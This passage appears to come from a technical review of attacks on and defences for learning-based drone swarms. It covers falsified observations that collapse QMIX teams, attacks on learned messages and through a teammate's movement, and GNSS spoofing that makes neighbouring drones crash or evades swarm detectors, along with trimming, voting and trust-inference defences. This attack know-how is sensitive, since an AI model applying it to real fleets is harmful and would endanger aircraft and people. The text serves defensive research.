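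Training does little to prepare a team for this, because it concentrates on joint actions that work. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the network that estimates a team's value learns by assuming that every agent will choose its best action. Its estimates are therefore unreliable when one agent does something else.

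In QMIX, the algorithm they tested, the team score cannot fall when one agent's score rises. Because the second drone gives lifting a higher score than waiting, QMIX has to rate "first waits, second lifts" at least as highly as "both wait", even though their true values are −20 and 0 respectively.

Teammates can also reduce the effect of a mistake. Zhu and colleagues studied teams that train to keep their safety cost, a running total of penalties for unsafe behaviour, below a limit. They prove that when some agents' actions push the cost up slightly, the other agents can cancel the increase if they still have some influence on the cost, though they may not have learned how to do so.

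The same work gives an upper bound on the added safety cost. The bound grows in proportion to the size of the errors and to the square of the number of agents affected. The measured cost grew more slowly. In a simulated robot-hand task divided among six agents, one team's safety cost was 7.2 without disturbance, 13.2 with false observations for one agent, 18.8 for two and 26.3 for three.

### The first test on a learned team

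Lin and colleagues were the first to attack a cooperative learned team through its observations. They trained five units with QMIX to fight five enemy units of the same types in the StarCraft challenge described earlier, then falsified only one unit's observations.

The unit had 96 inputs, each between −1 and 1. The absolute changes across all 96 added up to an average of 8.3 per time step. These changes cut the team's average reward from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9 per cent to zero.

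The total change of 8.3 is close to the 9.6 in the worked example, but it was not evenly spread. The method concentrated on the most influential inputs, so a few of them could change a lot. The changes were small in total, but a check on individual inputs might have caught some of them.

The affected unit typically left its team at the start and hid until the others were nearly beaten, then approached the enemy and died. Sometimes it drew some of its teammates after it.

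Much of this may not have depended on choosing the errors cleverly. Lin and colleagues also ran games in which they controlled the unit's actions directly, and when it acted at random, the team's win rate fell from 99.8 to 3.4 per cent. The two sides were evenly matched, so losing one unit's help was nearly enough to lose the battle. A team with members to spare might have held up better.

### Choosing a harmful action and inducing it

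To do this kind of damage, an attacker has to know which of the agent's actions would hurt the team. That depends on the teammates, the opponent and consequences many steps later. The attacker also has to find a false observation that leads the agent to take that action, which depends on the agent's own network.

An attack is much weaker if it only picks harmful actions or only finds input changes that alter what the unit does. When Lin and colleagues used a simple gradient-based change to the inputs to push the unit away from its preferred action, the team still won 28.7 per cent of its games, presumably because many of the resulting mistakes did little harm. When they aimed for the most harmful actions but adjusted the inputs only in small steps, the team won 83 per cent, because some actions are much harder to induce than others. Their full method favoured harmful actions that it could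 also induce. It lowered the team's reward by 10.62, almost as much as the 10.65 they achieved by controlling the unit directly.

The same split gives designers two defenses. They can make a policy less sensitive to its inputs, so that a harmful action is harder to induce, or train the teammates to cope when one agent behaves oddly, so that the action does less harm. A team that relies only on the first is unprotected when an agent goes wrong for a reason other than a false input.

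### Attackers who know less

Lin and colleagues computed their errors from the internals of the unit's network, which few outsiders would have access to. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) therefore used an attacker that could only record the agents' observations and add small errors to them. It had no access to the policies, the rewards or even the actions.

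Without the policy, the attacker cannot calculate the slopes in the formula. Andam and colleagues instead used the agreement between teammates' observations. Agents that look at the same scene receive related observations, so a network can learn to predict one agent's observation from the others'. The attacker then picks errors that make these predictions as wrong as possible. For example, if two drones are trying to surround a moving object, one might receive a position slightly too far left and the other a position slightly too far right. Each position looks plausible, but the two no longer match.

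The tests covered 22 environments: ten versions of a foraging game, six simulated warehouses and six StarCraft battles. About 1,000 recorded time steps were enough to train the prediction network, and collecting more brought no noticeable gain. The computed errors generally did more damage than the most harmful of four kinds of random noise with the same size limit. An attack that used the agents' networks served as the upper reference point.

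The false observations often delayed the team. In the foraging game, the smallest errors made episodes between 6 per cent shorter and 34 per cent longer than normal. With the largest errors, one task took 285.8 per cent longer and another took 12 per cent longer. A long enough delay would make a drone team fail because its batteries would run out before it finished.

This attack worked well mainly when it reached at least half of the agents. Andam and colleagues also tried a version that recorded nothing and pushed different agents' inputs in unrelated directions. The second version matched or beat the first in several foraging and warehouse tasks where agents saw little of their surroundings, but it was hardly better than random noise in three of the six StarCraft battles.

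Chen, Wang and colleagues reported a stronger result in 2026 in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*. Their attacker falsified the observations of only one agent at a time, choosing a new agent at each step according to the situation. It had no access to the team's networks, so it trained its own imitation of the team. They tested the attack in eight environments, six of which had a win rate. In four of those six (two StarCraft battles and two football scenarios), the team's win rate fell from 100 per cent to zero.

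The other two environments were StarCraft battles with larger teams, which still won 22 and 28 per cent of the time, probably because one confused member harms a team of 27 less than a team of five. Training against a range of attackers helped very little. Teams with that training also fell to zero in the same four environments, and the larger ones won 24 and 29 per cent of the time.

Chen and colleagues call their setting strictly black-box, but their attacker could watch the agents' observations and actions, practise in the same environment, and take control of agents while it prepared. That much access is realistic for a game or a widely sold product, but an outsider facing a private drone fleet would find it much harder to get.

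### Random noise of the same size

Sensor errors don't normally fall where they would do a policy the most harm, and all of these attackers needed some way to alter the agents' input. Andam and colleagues acknowledge that even their attacker without any information has to be able to insert errors. It is therefore fair to ask whether a team that copes with random noise is robust enough in practice.

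In the worked example, it would seem so. If each of the 96 inputs is wrong by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel. The typical change in the gap is

$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{96} \approx 0.0098,$$

about a tenth of the worst case. The drone would switch from left to right less than once in a million tries.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows that when the boundary between a network's decisions is fairly flat, random noise has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the worst-case error to change the decision, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) puts the factor at 15 or more. With only 16 inputs, the square-root rule gives a factor of 4. A drone that works from a short list of positions and speeds therefore has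 less natural protection from random noise than one that works from camera images.

Experiments on teams only sometimes agree with the theory. The first four rows below come from Zhu and colleagues, who falsified the observations of three of the six agents in the robot-hand task by at most 0.06 per input. Each of these rows is a team trained by a different method to limit its safety cost. The last row comes from *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025), which falsified all the observations of three agents chasing a target by at most 0.02.

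| Team | Measure | Undisturbed | Random errors | Computed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | Safety cost (lower is better) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | Safety cost | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | Safety cost | 26.9 | 46.9 | 46.8 |
| MACPO | Safety cost | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 |
| FACMAC | Reward (higher is better) | 194.7 | 180.6 | 189.2 |

Random noise barely raised the safety cost of the first two teams, while computed errors of the same size raised it by about 20 points, so a test with random noise alone would have been badly misleading. For the next two teams, random noise was just as harmful as the computed errors, so an attacker would not need precise access to make them unsafe.

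The computed errors were harder to notice, however. Random noise lowered the task reward of all four teams, whereas the computed errors left it slightly above normal. An operator who tracked only task reward would not have noticed that the team had become less safe.

Random errors harmed the chasing team more than computed errors within the same limit, so the calculation had failed to find the most damaging ones. Guo and colleagues found that their computed errors changed the agents' actions less than random ones did, which may explain the result. Each agent in this task also has only 16 inputs, which makes random noise relatively strong.

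Chen and colleagues compared random errors in every agent's observations with computed errors in one agent's observations at a time. The random errors did roughly as much damage, and slightly more in the two battles with larger teams, but they had to be two to three times as large.

Protection against one kind of error may not carry over to the other. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles (2025)* tested driving policies with random noise to simulate sensor measurement error. One policy trained against computed errors still changed its actions noticeably under random ones. The changes were moderate and probably not dangerous, but a designer who tested only computed errors would have missed them.

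### Which real faults resemble them

A healthy sensor's fast, independent jitter is the closest thing to random noise. It varies across inputs and over time, so much of it cancels out.

Many other faults affect several inputs in the same direction and last for a while. Among tall buildings, for example, satellite positioning signals bounce off walls before they reach the receiver. Zongo and colleagues cite position errors of 10 to 60 metres from this cause. If a drone's estimate of its own position is 10 metres too far east, every neighbour with a correct position appears 10 metres too far west.

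In the worked example, every slope has the same sign, so a calibration fault that lowered all the inputs by 0.1 would produce the worst case without any attacker. Real slopes usually have mixed signs, so part of a shared error cancels. But a persistent error doesn't average out over time as jitter does, so a drone may make the same wrong choice for as long as the fault lasts.

Harmful directions may also be easier to hit by accident than the formula implies. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness (2023)* found many input changes that disrupt learned policies without being computed from any particular policy. Its agents had high-dimensional inputs, so the finding may apply more to drones with cameras than to drones that exchange a few coordinates.

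Missing data can disrupt coordination too. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes an attack that blanks out selected parts of agents' observations so that two groups of agents stop working together. Failed sensors and lost messages also leave blanks, but those blanks aren't chosen to disrupt the team.

Deliberate interference with a positioning signal falls between a computed attack and an ordinary fault, because the attacker controls only a few of the drone's inputs but can choose the direction of the error and keep it up. Fawzi and colleagues' result gives a rough idea of how much this limited control protects the drone. An attacker who can combine only $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$ needs an error about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as an attacker who can use all $d$. With 6 directions out of 96, the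 error must be about 4 times as large, while random noise must be nearly 10 times as large. A policy tested only with random noise could therefore have much less margin against deliberate interference than its test results suggest.

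## Faulty or hostile teammates and messages

A drone with accurate sensors and a sound policy can still fail because of a teammate. Researchers call a team member Byzantine if it may act or report in any way, through a fault or under hostile control. The name comes from a 1982 puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors. A drone can be Byzantine without being hostile, for example if its altimeter is stuck or if it reports a false position because its sensors were spoofed.

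A faulty or hostile drone can mislead its teammates with false reports and with its movements. The false reports are the simpler problem, at least when each one is a single number.

### One false report in an average

Suppose five drones want to fly at the same height and each proposes one. Four propose 10 metres and the fifth proposes 100. The average is

$$\frac{4 \times 10 + 100}{5} = 28,$$

so all five would climb to a height that none of them proposed. The median, the middle value once the proposals are in order, stays at 10. The fifth drone can move the average as far as it likes by proposing a more extreme number, but it cannot move the median while the other four agree. If three of the five drones are bad, however, they control the median too.

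In a large swarm each drone hears only its neighbours, so the drones average in rounds. In each round, every drone replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. If all of them are honest and the network is connected, they end up with the same value. A single drone that never changes its value can pull all the others towards it. If the fifth drone repeats 100 in every round, the honest four move from 10 to 28, then to 42.4, and reach about 90 after ten rounds.

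### Discarding extreme values

The Weighted Mean Subsequence Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR, makes repeated averaging harder to hijack. The designer picks a number $F$, the most bad neighbours that any drone should have to tolerate. In every round, each drone then does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the $F$ highest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
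3. Among the values below its own, it discards the $F$ lowest in the same way.
4. It takes a weighted average of its own value and the ones that remain.

With $F = 1$, a drone at 11 metres that receives 9, 10, 12 and 100 discards the 9 and the 100. With equal weights, its own value and the remaining two average 11. A plain average of all five values would have been 28.4.

A bad drone might send a moderate value that survives the trimming. If that value is above the receiver's own, the receiver must have discarded $F$ other values at least as high. At most $F-1$ of those came from bad drones, so at least one came from an honest drone. The surviving value therefore lies between the receiver's own value and an honest drone's. A bad drone can influence where the team settles, but it cannot pull the honest drones outside the range in which they started.

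Trimming also removes honest links, and without enough links the drones may never agree. For example, ten honest drones might form two groups of five, where each drone hears the other four in its group and one drone in the other group. One group starts at 50 metres and the other at 60. With $F = 1$, each drone discards the one value it hears from the other group, so the groups stay 10 metres apart forever. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) warns that W-MSR can fail in this way even with no faulty or hostile robots.

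The condition that rules this out is called $r$-robustness. Pick any two groups of drones that do not overlap. In an $r$-robust network, as *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) explains, at least one of the two groups contains a drone with at least $r$ neighbours outside its own group. The ten drones above form only a 1-robust network. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives two conditions for W-MSR to work:

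- If each drone may have up to $F$ bad neighbours, a $(2F+1)$-robust network is enough.
- If the whole network contains at most $F$ bad drones, it must be $(F+1, F+1)$-robust, a somewhat stronger property than $(F+1)$-robustness. This condition is both necessary and sufficient.

The first condition requires many links. Even when every drone receives messages from every other, the network is only $r$-robust for $r$ up to half the number of drones, rounded up. Tolerating $F$ bad neighbours therefore requires at least $4F+1$ drones, which means five for one bad neighbour and nine for two. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes the strict condition as a trade-off for using an algorithm that needs little computation.

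The second condition is easier to meet, but it assumes that a bad drone broadcasts the same value to everyone. Suppose honest drones A and B are at 10 and 20 metres, and a third drone sends 10 to A and 20 to B. With $F = 1$, A discards B's 20, B discards A's 10, and neither ever moves. The first condition also covers drones that send different values to different neighbours.

*Resilient Networking in Formation Flying UAVs* (2020) applies W-MSR to drones in formation, whose links change as they move. The network has to stay robust throughout the manoeuvre, so the drones may need to fly closer together or use longer-range radios. Relaying messages can reduce the number of direct links they need, as Yuan and Ishii (2022) showed in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, but relayed values can arrive late. The set of bad drones may also change during a flight. *Resilient Consensus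 Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020) finds that an attacker who moves from one agent to another can easily defeat the usual trimming, because an agent that has just recovered may still hold a corrupted value.

### Misleading teammates by moving

A hostile drone can also mislead its teammates without sending anything, because learned policies often use a teammate's position to decide what to do next. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (AMI; Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that exploits this. The attacker controls one agent, which it cannot choose. It cannot alter the other agents' observations and does not know their networks or rewards, but it can practise against them in a simulator that shows it the full state.

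As with false observations, the attacker needs changes in behaviour that are both harmful and possible to induce. A common measure of influence between agents is mutual information. Leaving out the state, on which every term also depends, it is

$$I(a^\alpha; a_i) = H(a_i) - H(a_i \mid a^\alpha),$$

where $a^\alpha$ is the attacker's action, $a_i$ is teammate $i$'s next action and $H$ measures uncertainty. The score is high when the attacker's action helps to predict the teammate's. But an attacker can raise it simply by following its teammates around, which makes its movements informative and harmless. Li and colleagues therefore dropped the second term and rewarded the attacker only for changing what the teammates were likely to do. When they put the second term back in a simulated running task, the attack became weaker than the ordinary adversarial training that Gleave and colleagues had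 used.

During training, a separate learner picks a target action for each teammate and learns by trial and error which combinations of targets do the most damage. The attacker earns a bonus for pushing its teammates towards those targets. When a teammate is easy to influence, the attacker aims for a precise target. Otherwise, it only tries to keep the teammate from its best action.

In a StarCraft battle of ten units against eleven, the attacker drew some of its teammates north before they turned east, so they reached the enemy later than the rest. The first arrivals faced the whole enemy force while the others were still out of range. The survivors then fired at different targets instead of destroying one enemy at a time. The detour would do a single unit little harm, but it was disastrous when only part of the team took it.

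Li and colleagues compared AMI with other attacks on 12 simulated tasks, and it was the strongest in 10. Six of the tasks were StarCraft battles, and in the other six several agents controlled the joints of one simulated robot. The researchers also tested AMI on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place, scoring each attack higher the farther apart the robots were. Over ten trials per method, AMI scored 5.43 higher than the best rival attack, a statistically significant difference.

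The damage to the real robots was still modest. AMI lured one robot away to join the attacker, while the others gathered as usual. Under the rival attacks, all the honest robots gathered and the attacker drove off, which is enough to raise the score. The robot test shows that one member can mislead another through movement alone, but the evidence that it can ruin a whole team comes from simulation. A later attack, Wolfpack, also targets the teammates that come to help the first victim.

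### Inferring which teammate to trust

A drone can ignore a number a teammate sends, but it still has to avoid that teammate and plan around what it might do. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents EIR-MAPPO, a method that trains agents to work out which teammates are trustworthy. Each agent has a hidden type, either cooperative or hostile. The other agents estimate that type from their own histories and take the estimate into account when they act.

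Bayes' rule shows how such an estimate should change. Suppose a drone gives a teammate a 12.5 per cent chance of being hostile, and the teammate then turns away from the task. If a hostile agent does this 60 per cent of the time and a cooperative one 10 per cent, the chance rises to

$$\frac{0.125 \times 0.6}{0.125 \times 0.6 + 0.875 \times 0.1} \approx 46\%.$$

A second, independent turn away raises the estimate to about 84 per cent. Calculating it exactly requires the teammates' policies, which a drone does not have in flight, so EIR-MAPPO trains a network with a memory to estimate it. The simulator provides the correct answers during training. Half of the training episodes have no hostile agent, so the team also practises normal cooperation.

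The policy then aims for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat{\pi}} V_\theta(s)\Big],$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the hostile agent's policy and $V_\theta(s)$ is the team's expected reward from state $s$ if the types are $\theta$. Older methods used the fixed starting probabilities $p(\theta)$ in place of $p(\theta \mid H)$. That forces one compromise between trusting everyone and guarding against everyone, however much the teammates' behaviour has revealed. Li and colleagues prove that, as the evidence accumulates without limit, their approach does at least as well against the worst attacker. In a short encounter there may be too little evidence for the proof to apply.

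They tested EIR-MAPPO by training a new attacker against each finished team, for each agent in turn. In all three tasks, the team stayed close to the best reward that it could achieve with a hostile member:

- In a two-player game, the players had to choose matching actions in one state and different actions in another. Against a hostile partner, the best a player can do is choose at random and succeed in about half of the 100 rounds. EIR-MAPPO came close to this limit of 50.
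- In a foraging task with four agents, it came close to the limit of 1.0.
- In a StarCraft battle of four units against three, which left three loyal units against three enemies, it came close to the limit of 20.

EIR-MAPPO's reward, averaged over a wider range of disturbances that included random teammates and false observations, was 5.81, 5.88 and 25.45 per cent higher than the other methods' in the three tasks. It also cooperated about as well as ordinary MAPPO when every agent was loyal. In StarCraft, a hostile unit lured two MADDPG agents away and left the third to face three enemies alone. The EIR-MAPPO units stayed together, concentrated their fire and pulled back when damaged. They also coped with false observations, though they had not trained on any, probably because a deceived teammate takes wrong actions just as a hostile one does.

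These tests left out some of the worst things a hostile drone could do. The StarCraft attacker could not shoot its teammates, and Li and colleagues switched off collisions in the foraging task so that the attacker could not block the others. Each episode also had at most one hostile agent, whose type never changed. This training therefore does not prepare a team for a drone that builds up trust by cooperating for ten minutes and then turns on its teammates.

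### Altered messages between agents

Some teams learn their own messages, which may be strings of bits that mean nothing to people. In *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (2023), Wu, Ye and colleagues attacked such teams by flipping bits in messages in transit. The attacker had recordings of the agents' observations, messages and actions, but had no access to their policies or rewards and could not practise on the team. It trained imitations of the agents and used them to find bit flips that would steer the agents away from their usual behaviour.

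They tried the attack on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. In the first task, robots that could not see the prey had to catch it using their teammates' messages. In the second, the pursuers could see the prey only at close range. In the third, a speaker told a listener which coloured goal to visit. The table compares the attack with flipping the same number of bits at random, with results averaged over three episodes. The team wants contact with the prey or goal, so higher numbers are better in every column.

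| Task | Reward, random flips | Reward, chosen flips | Contact, random flips | Contact, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind capture | −0.18 | −0.71 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Short-range pursuit | −0.02 | −0.78 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Speaker and listener | −0.21 | −0.43 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

The pursuit figures are averages of the four robots' separate results, because the published summary repeats the blind-capture figures for that attack. Wu and colleagues report that their attack cut rewards by an average of 201 per cent relative to random flips, but percentages mean little when rewards are so close to zero. Three episodes per task is also a small sample. The direction of the results is clear, though, and matches that of simulations with many more episodes.

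Flipping a few bits was enough in some cases. Each capture robot received 48 bits at a time, and in simulation the attack that did the most damage per bit flipped about 7.5 per cent of them, or three to four bits. In the pursuit task, random flips had little effect because the pursuers could rely on what they saw, but deliberately chosen flips made them ignore prey they could see.

The robots had no protection against tampering. Wu and colleagues suggest a parity bit, which records whether the number of ones in a message is odd or even. It detects tampering that flips an odd number of bits but misses an even number. A cryptographic authentication code would catch nearly all tampering in transit, but not false messages from a sender that is faulty or under hostile control, because those would carry a valid code.

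In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) asked which messages matter most. Their attacker knows the victim's network completely. For each message, it adds up the absolute slopes of an attack objective with respect to the numbers in the message. These slopes are much like the $g_i$ in the last section. The attacker then alters the messages with the largest totals, picks the agent most sensitive to them, and acts only when the total exceeds a threshold.

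This was the most effective attack in half of 30 scenarios, where it did 42 per cent better on average than the alternatives. It tended to work better in more complex environments and against agents that shared their full observations. Some teams scored higher under attack than without it, which suggests that their training had left them with poor policies. Designers can use the same ranking to check whether a team depends too heavily on one sender or one moment.

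### Voting over small sets of messages

Trimming requires numbers that can be put in order, and learned messages usually can't be. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) instead compares the actions that messages lead to. An agent in a team of $N$ receives $N-1$ messages. It forms every set of $k$ messages and runs the same policy on each set together with its own observations. It then takes the most common action, or the median if actions are continuous, such as acceleration.

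If $C$ of the messages are bad, the guarantee for continuous actions requires clean sets to outnumber the rest:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

In a team of ten, each agent receives nine messages, which form 36 pairs. The guarantee holds with two bad messages, because 21 pairs, more than half, are still clean, but it fails with three, which leave only 15. Using single messages instead of pairs would tolerate up to four bad messages out of nine, but the policy could never combine what two teammates had seen. Larger sets improve performance in normal conditions but give less protection.

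Sun and colleagues tested pairs in a foraging task with nine agents and an inventory task with ten. With one or two bad senders, reward stayed close to its normal level. With three, the guarantee no longer applied, but the defence still did better than none. Without the defence, agents under a strong attack sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages. Adversarial training did not help, perhaps because the false messages could be so large and come from any teammate.

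For continuous actions, the guarantee is only that each component of the action lies within the range that clean sets suggest. If the clean sets suggest 40 and 50 kilometres an hour, 45 is probably safe too. But if a drone has to pass a mast, a value within the range can be dangerous. Suppose 10 of its 21 clean pairs suggest steering left and 11 suggest right, while the 15 pairs with bad messages suggest flying straight on. The median is then straight on, and the drone hits the mast. Sun and colleagues note that the method works best when the clean suggestions are close together.

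It also needs more computation. With ten agents and sets of two, each decision takes 36 runs of the policy. With thirty agents and three bad senders, the sets could be as large as five, but sets of that size would take 118,755 runs per decision. Sampling some of the sets at random reduces the work, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability.

### Lone warnings and faulty majorities

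All of these defences can reject a true report because it is unusual. Suppose one of ten drones flies ahead and detects a power cable. Its warning is an outlier among reports of clear air, so trimming discards it. In a vote over pairs, the warning appears in only 8 of a teammate's 36 pairs, and the other 28 can outvote it. Agents that infer trust from behaviour may also trust the drone less when it swerves to avoid a cable they cannot see.

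A different rule makes sense for warnings like this. If heeding a false alarm wastes a minute of flying and ignoring a true one is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, a drone should heed any lone warning with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being true. A hostile teammate could use this rule to delay the swarm with false alarms, so each drone might limit how often it responds to the same sender unless its own sensors confirm the danger.

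W-MSR and the voting method also rely on the designer's guess at the maximum number of bad members. If nine neighbours each fail independently 1 per cent of the time, more than two are bad at once only about 8 times in 100,000. But a faulty software update can give every drone that installs it the same wrong altitude. If most of the drones install it, the majority is wrong, and the others ignore any drone that missed the update because its altitude is the outlier.

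## False positions and missing sensors

Voting and trimming rely on disagreement between reports, so they help little when every drone receives the same false report. This happens when spoofing or reflections off buildings make one aircraft's satellite position wrong, because it broadcasts the same false position to all its neighbours. Jamming leaves a drone with no position, and a swarm may cope well with one of these faults and badly with the other.

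### How one drone's false position makes another crash

To see how small an error could cause a crash like the five-drone one described earlier, suppose a drone has an obstacle close by on its left. The avoidance term pushes it to the right, away from the obstacle, at 1.0 metre per second. A neighbour is flying beyond the obstacle, also to the left, and the formation term pulls the drone towards that neighbour at a speed of

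$$0.1 \times (d - 10) \text{ metres per second},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two drones in metres. At the true distance of 12 metres, the pull is 0.2, so the drone moves away from the obstacle at $1.0 - 0.2 = 0.8$ metres per second.

Now a false signal makes the neighbour appear 10 metres further left than it is. The reported distance is 22 metres, so the pull rises to 1.2 and the drone moves towards the obstacle at 0.2 metres per second.

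The drone in danger has the correct positions for itself and the obstacle. The first 8 metres of error cancel the push from the obstacle, and the last 2 metres reverse the drone's direction.

If the neighbour hovered and the push stayed constant, the drone would stop after 2 metres, when the reported distance had fallen to 20 metres. It would hit the obstacle only if the obstacle was less than 2 metres away or the neighbour kept moving away. Many rules also strengthen the push as the obstacle gets closer, which makes a collision less likely. But the spoofed drone steers by its own false position, so it may actually leave its place and draw others after it.

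An obstacle ought to rule out some directions altogether, but in a sum of terms a large enough error elsewhere can outweigh it.

### Searching for these crashes in simulation

Yao and colleagues call this a swarm propagation vulnerability, and they wrote two fuzzers to search for it. A fuzzer tries many inputs to find one that makes a system fail. The input here is a false position for one drone, and a search succeeds only if a different drone then collides with something or stops making progress.

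SwarmFuzzGraph identifies the drones that most influence others, starts with those, and adjusts the false data step by step to bring a second drone closer to an obstacle. SwarmFuzzBinary compares a flight without spoofing to one with spoofing throughout. If the second drone passes the obstacle on opposite sides in the two flights, some amount of spoofing in between should make it hit the obstacle.

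The researchers tested two flocking algorithms in a simulator called SwarmLab. The Vicsek algorithm, which has also controlled 30 real drones, guided a swarm past one obstacle to a destination 233.5 metres away. The Olfati-Saber algorithm guided a swarm as it explored a 300-metre by 300-metre area with 14 obstacles. Without spoofing, no mission had a collision. The table shows the share of missions in which each tool found a failure. Each figure is based on 100 missions.

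| Tool and algorithm | Position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwarmFuzzGraph, Vicsek | 5 m | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| SwarmFuzzGraph, Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Vicsek | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

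SwarmFuzzGraph succeeded in an average of 48.8 per cent of the Vicsek missions, and SwarmFuzzBinary succeeded in 60.2 per cent. SwarmFuzzBinary also succeeded in 86.5 per cent of the Olfati-Saber missions. SwarmFuzzGraph found no failures in the Olfati-Saber algorithm, so anyone who had run only that tool might have concluded that the algorithm was safe.

Drones using the Olfati-Saber algorithm still collided, even though it gives avoiding collisions priority over keeping formation. The collisions happened differently from the one in the worked example. In one case, the spoofed drone's false position drew a second drone up to an obstacle, where its neighbours hemmed it in and it stopped, and a third drone flew into it. In another, two drones collided when one swerved round an obstacle into the other's path. The two algorithms were tested on very different missions, so the percentages do not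 show which is safer.

Larger swarms did worse in every row, probably in part because they were more crowded. Each swarm started within roughly the same area, so 15 drones had less room to manoeuvre than five. The search also had more pairs of spoofed drone and victim to choose from, with 210 for 15 drones and 20 for five. The experiment does not separate these effects from swarm size itself, and wider spacing might reduce the danger.

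The percentages are also a poor guide to how often an ordinary fault would cause a crash, because they come from a deliberate search. In the five-drone Vicsek missions with a 10-metre error, a search that chose the drones and the timing at random succeeded in 8 per cent of missions, compared with 49 per cent for SwarmFuzzGraph.

The simulations left out wind, and the researchers used software to add a constant position error. Both algorithms relied entirely on satellite positioning to avoid collisions. A drone with a camera or rangefinder might do better, although the drone in the worked example has the obstacle's correct position and still flies towards it.

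### Errors too small for a single drone's checks

Satellite positions are often a few metres off in normal use, so a check that reacted to every such error would constantly raise false alarms. According to Yao and colleagues, most defences for single drones therefore ignore errors of up to 10 metres. This is reasonable for a drone flying alone in open air, which can be 10 metres off course without hitting anything.

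In a swarm, the same error also affects the neighbours' steering. In the worked example, a 10-metre position error produces 1.0 metre per second of false velocity, as much as the obstacle's entire push. Running the single-drone check on every drone would not help, because the spoofed drone's error is within the limit and the drone that crashes has no position error.

A better check compares the reported positions with distances the drones measure themselves. The reports in the example put the two drones 22 metres apart, but a ranging sensor would measure 12, a difference far larger than the sensor's normal error. One mismatch does not show which drone's report is wrong. With several neighbours, the wrong report probably comes from the drone whose measured distances to all the others disagree with the reported positions. Designers can also train policies on corrupted positions so that the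 policies leave a margin for error.

### When the whole swarm shifts together

Comparing distances does not work if every drone has the same error. When false signals move the reported positions of drones $i$ and $j$ by the same amount $b$, the separation between them stays the same:

$$(x_i + b) - (x_j + b) = x_i - x_j.$$

Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, explain that a check using only relative positions and distances cannot detect a false position shift shared by the whole swarm. They reproduced one published detector of this kind and tested it on a slow shared shift. It raised an alarm 1.7 per cent of the time, below its 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

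A shift shared by all the drones preserves their spacing, so they don't collide with each other, but the whole formation can drift into a building or over a crowd.

Drones can use their motion sensors to detect false satellite positions, but detection alone does not give them their correct positions. In Park and Yoo's simulations, a monitor compared satellite positions with each drone's own estimate of its motion. They tested attacks that shifted the satellite position at different speeds, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 20 attacks at each speed. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten normal flights.

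For that, at least one drone needs a position from an independent source, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. Park and Yoo gave some of the drones such references. A central computer works out the shape of the formation from the measured distances, then fits that shape to the reference positions and rejects references that disagree with the rest. In simulation, this method located the drones without references with a median error of 0.39 metres, while their satellite positions had shifted by about 10.1 metres.

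The references have to be spread out, because if they lie in a straight line, a formation and its mirror image fit them equally well. There also have to be enough of them. With only three references, the error for distant drones rose from 14.5 metres in a swarm of 16 to 37.2 metres in a swarm of 128. The references must not fail together either. When Park and Yoo introduced shared errors at a co-failure rate of 10 per cent, the detection rate fell from 100 to 17 per cent.

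*Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, 2026) describes another approach, which is to look for traces of the false signal in the raw measurements that receivers use to compute positions. A real satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, so its signal reaches every drone in a swarm from practically the same direction. A false signal comes from much closer, so its direction differs slightly from drone to drone. This difference may not show in the computed positions, but the drones can detect it by pooling their raw measurements.

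In simulation, 16 drones detected a shared shift in 13 to 60 per cent of ten-second windows while they flew straight and, with precise receivers, in every window while the formation turned. An earlier countermeasure detected it in 5 per cent of windows at most. Even 13 per cent may be useful, because ten independent windows at that rate would detect the shift about 75 per cent of the time, though false alarms would accumulate too. The method has not yet been tested in flight on real drones.

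### A zero, a frozen value and an honest "unknown"

Most neural networks take a fixed-length list of numbers, so when a sensor or link drops out, the software still has to fill the gap with some value.

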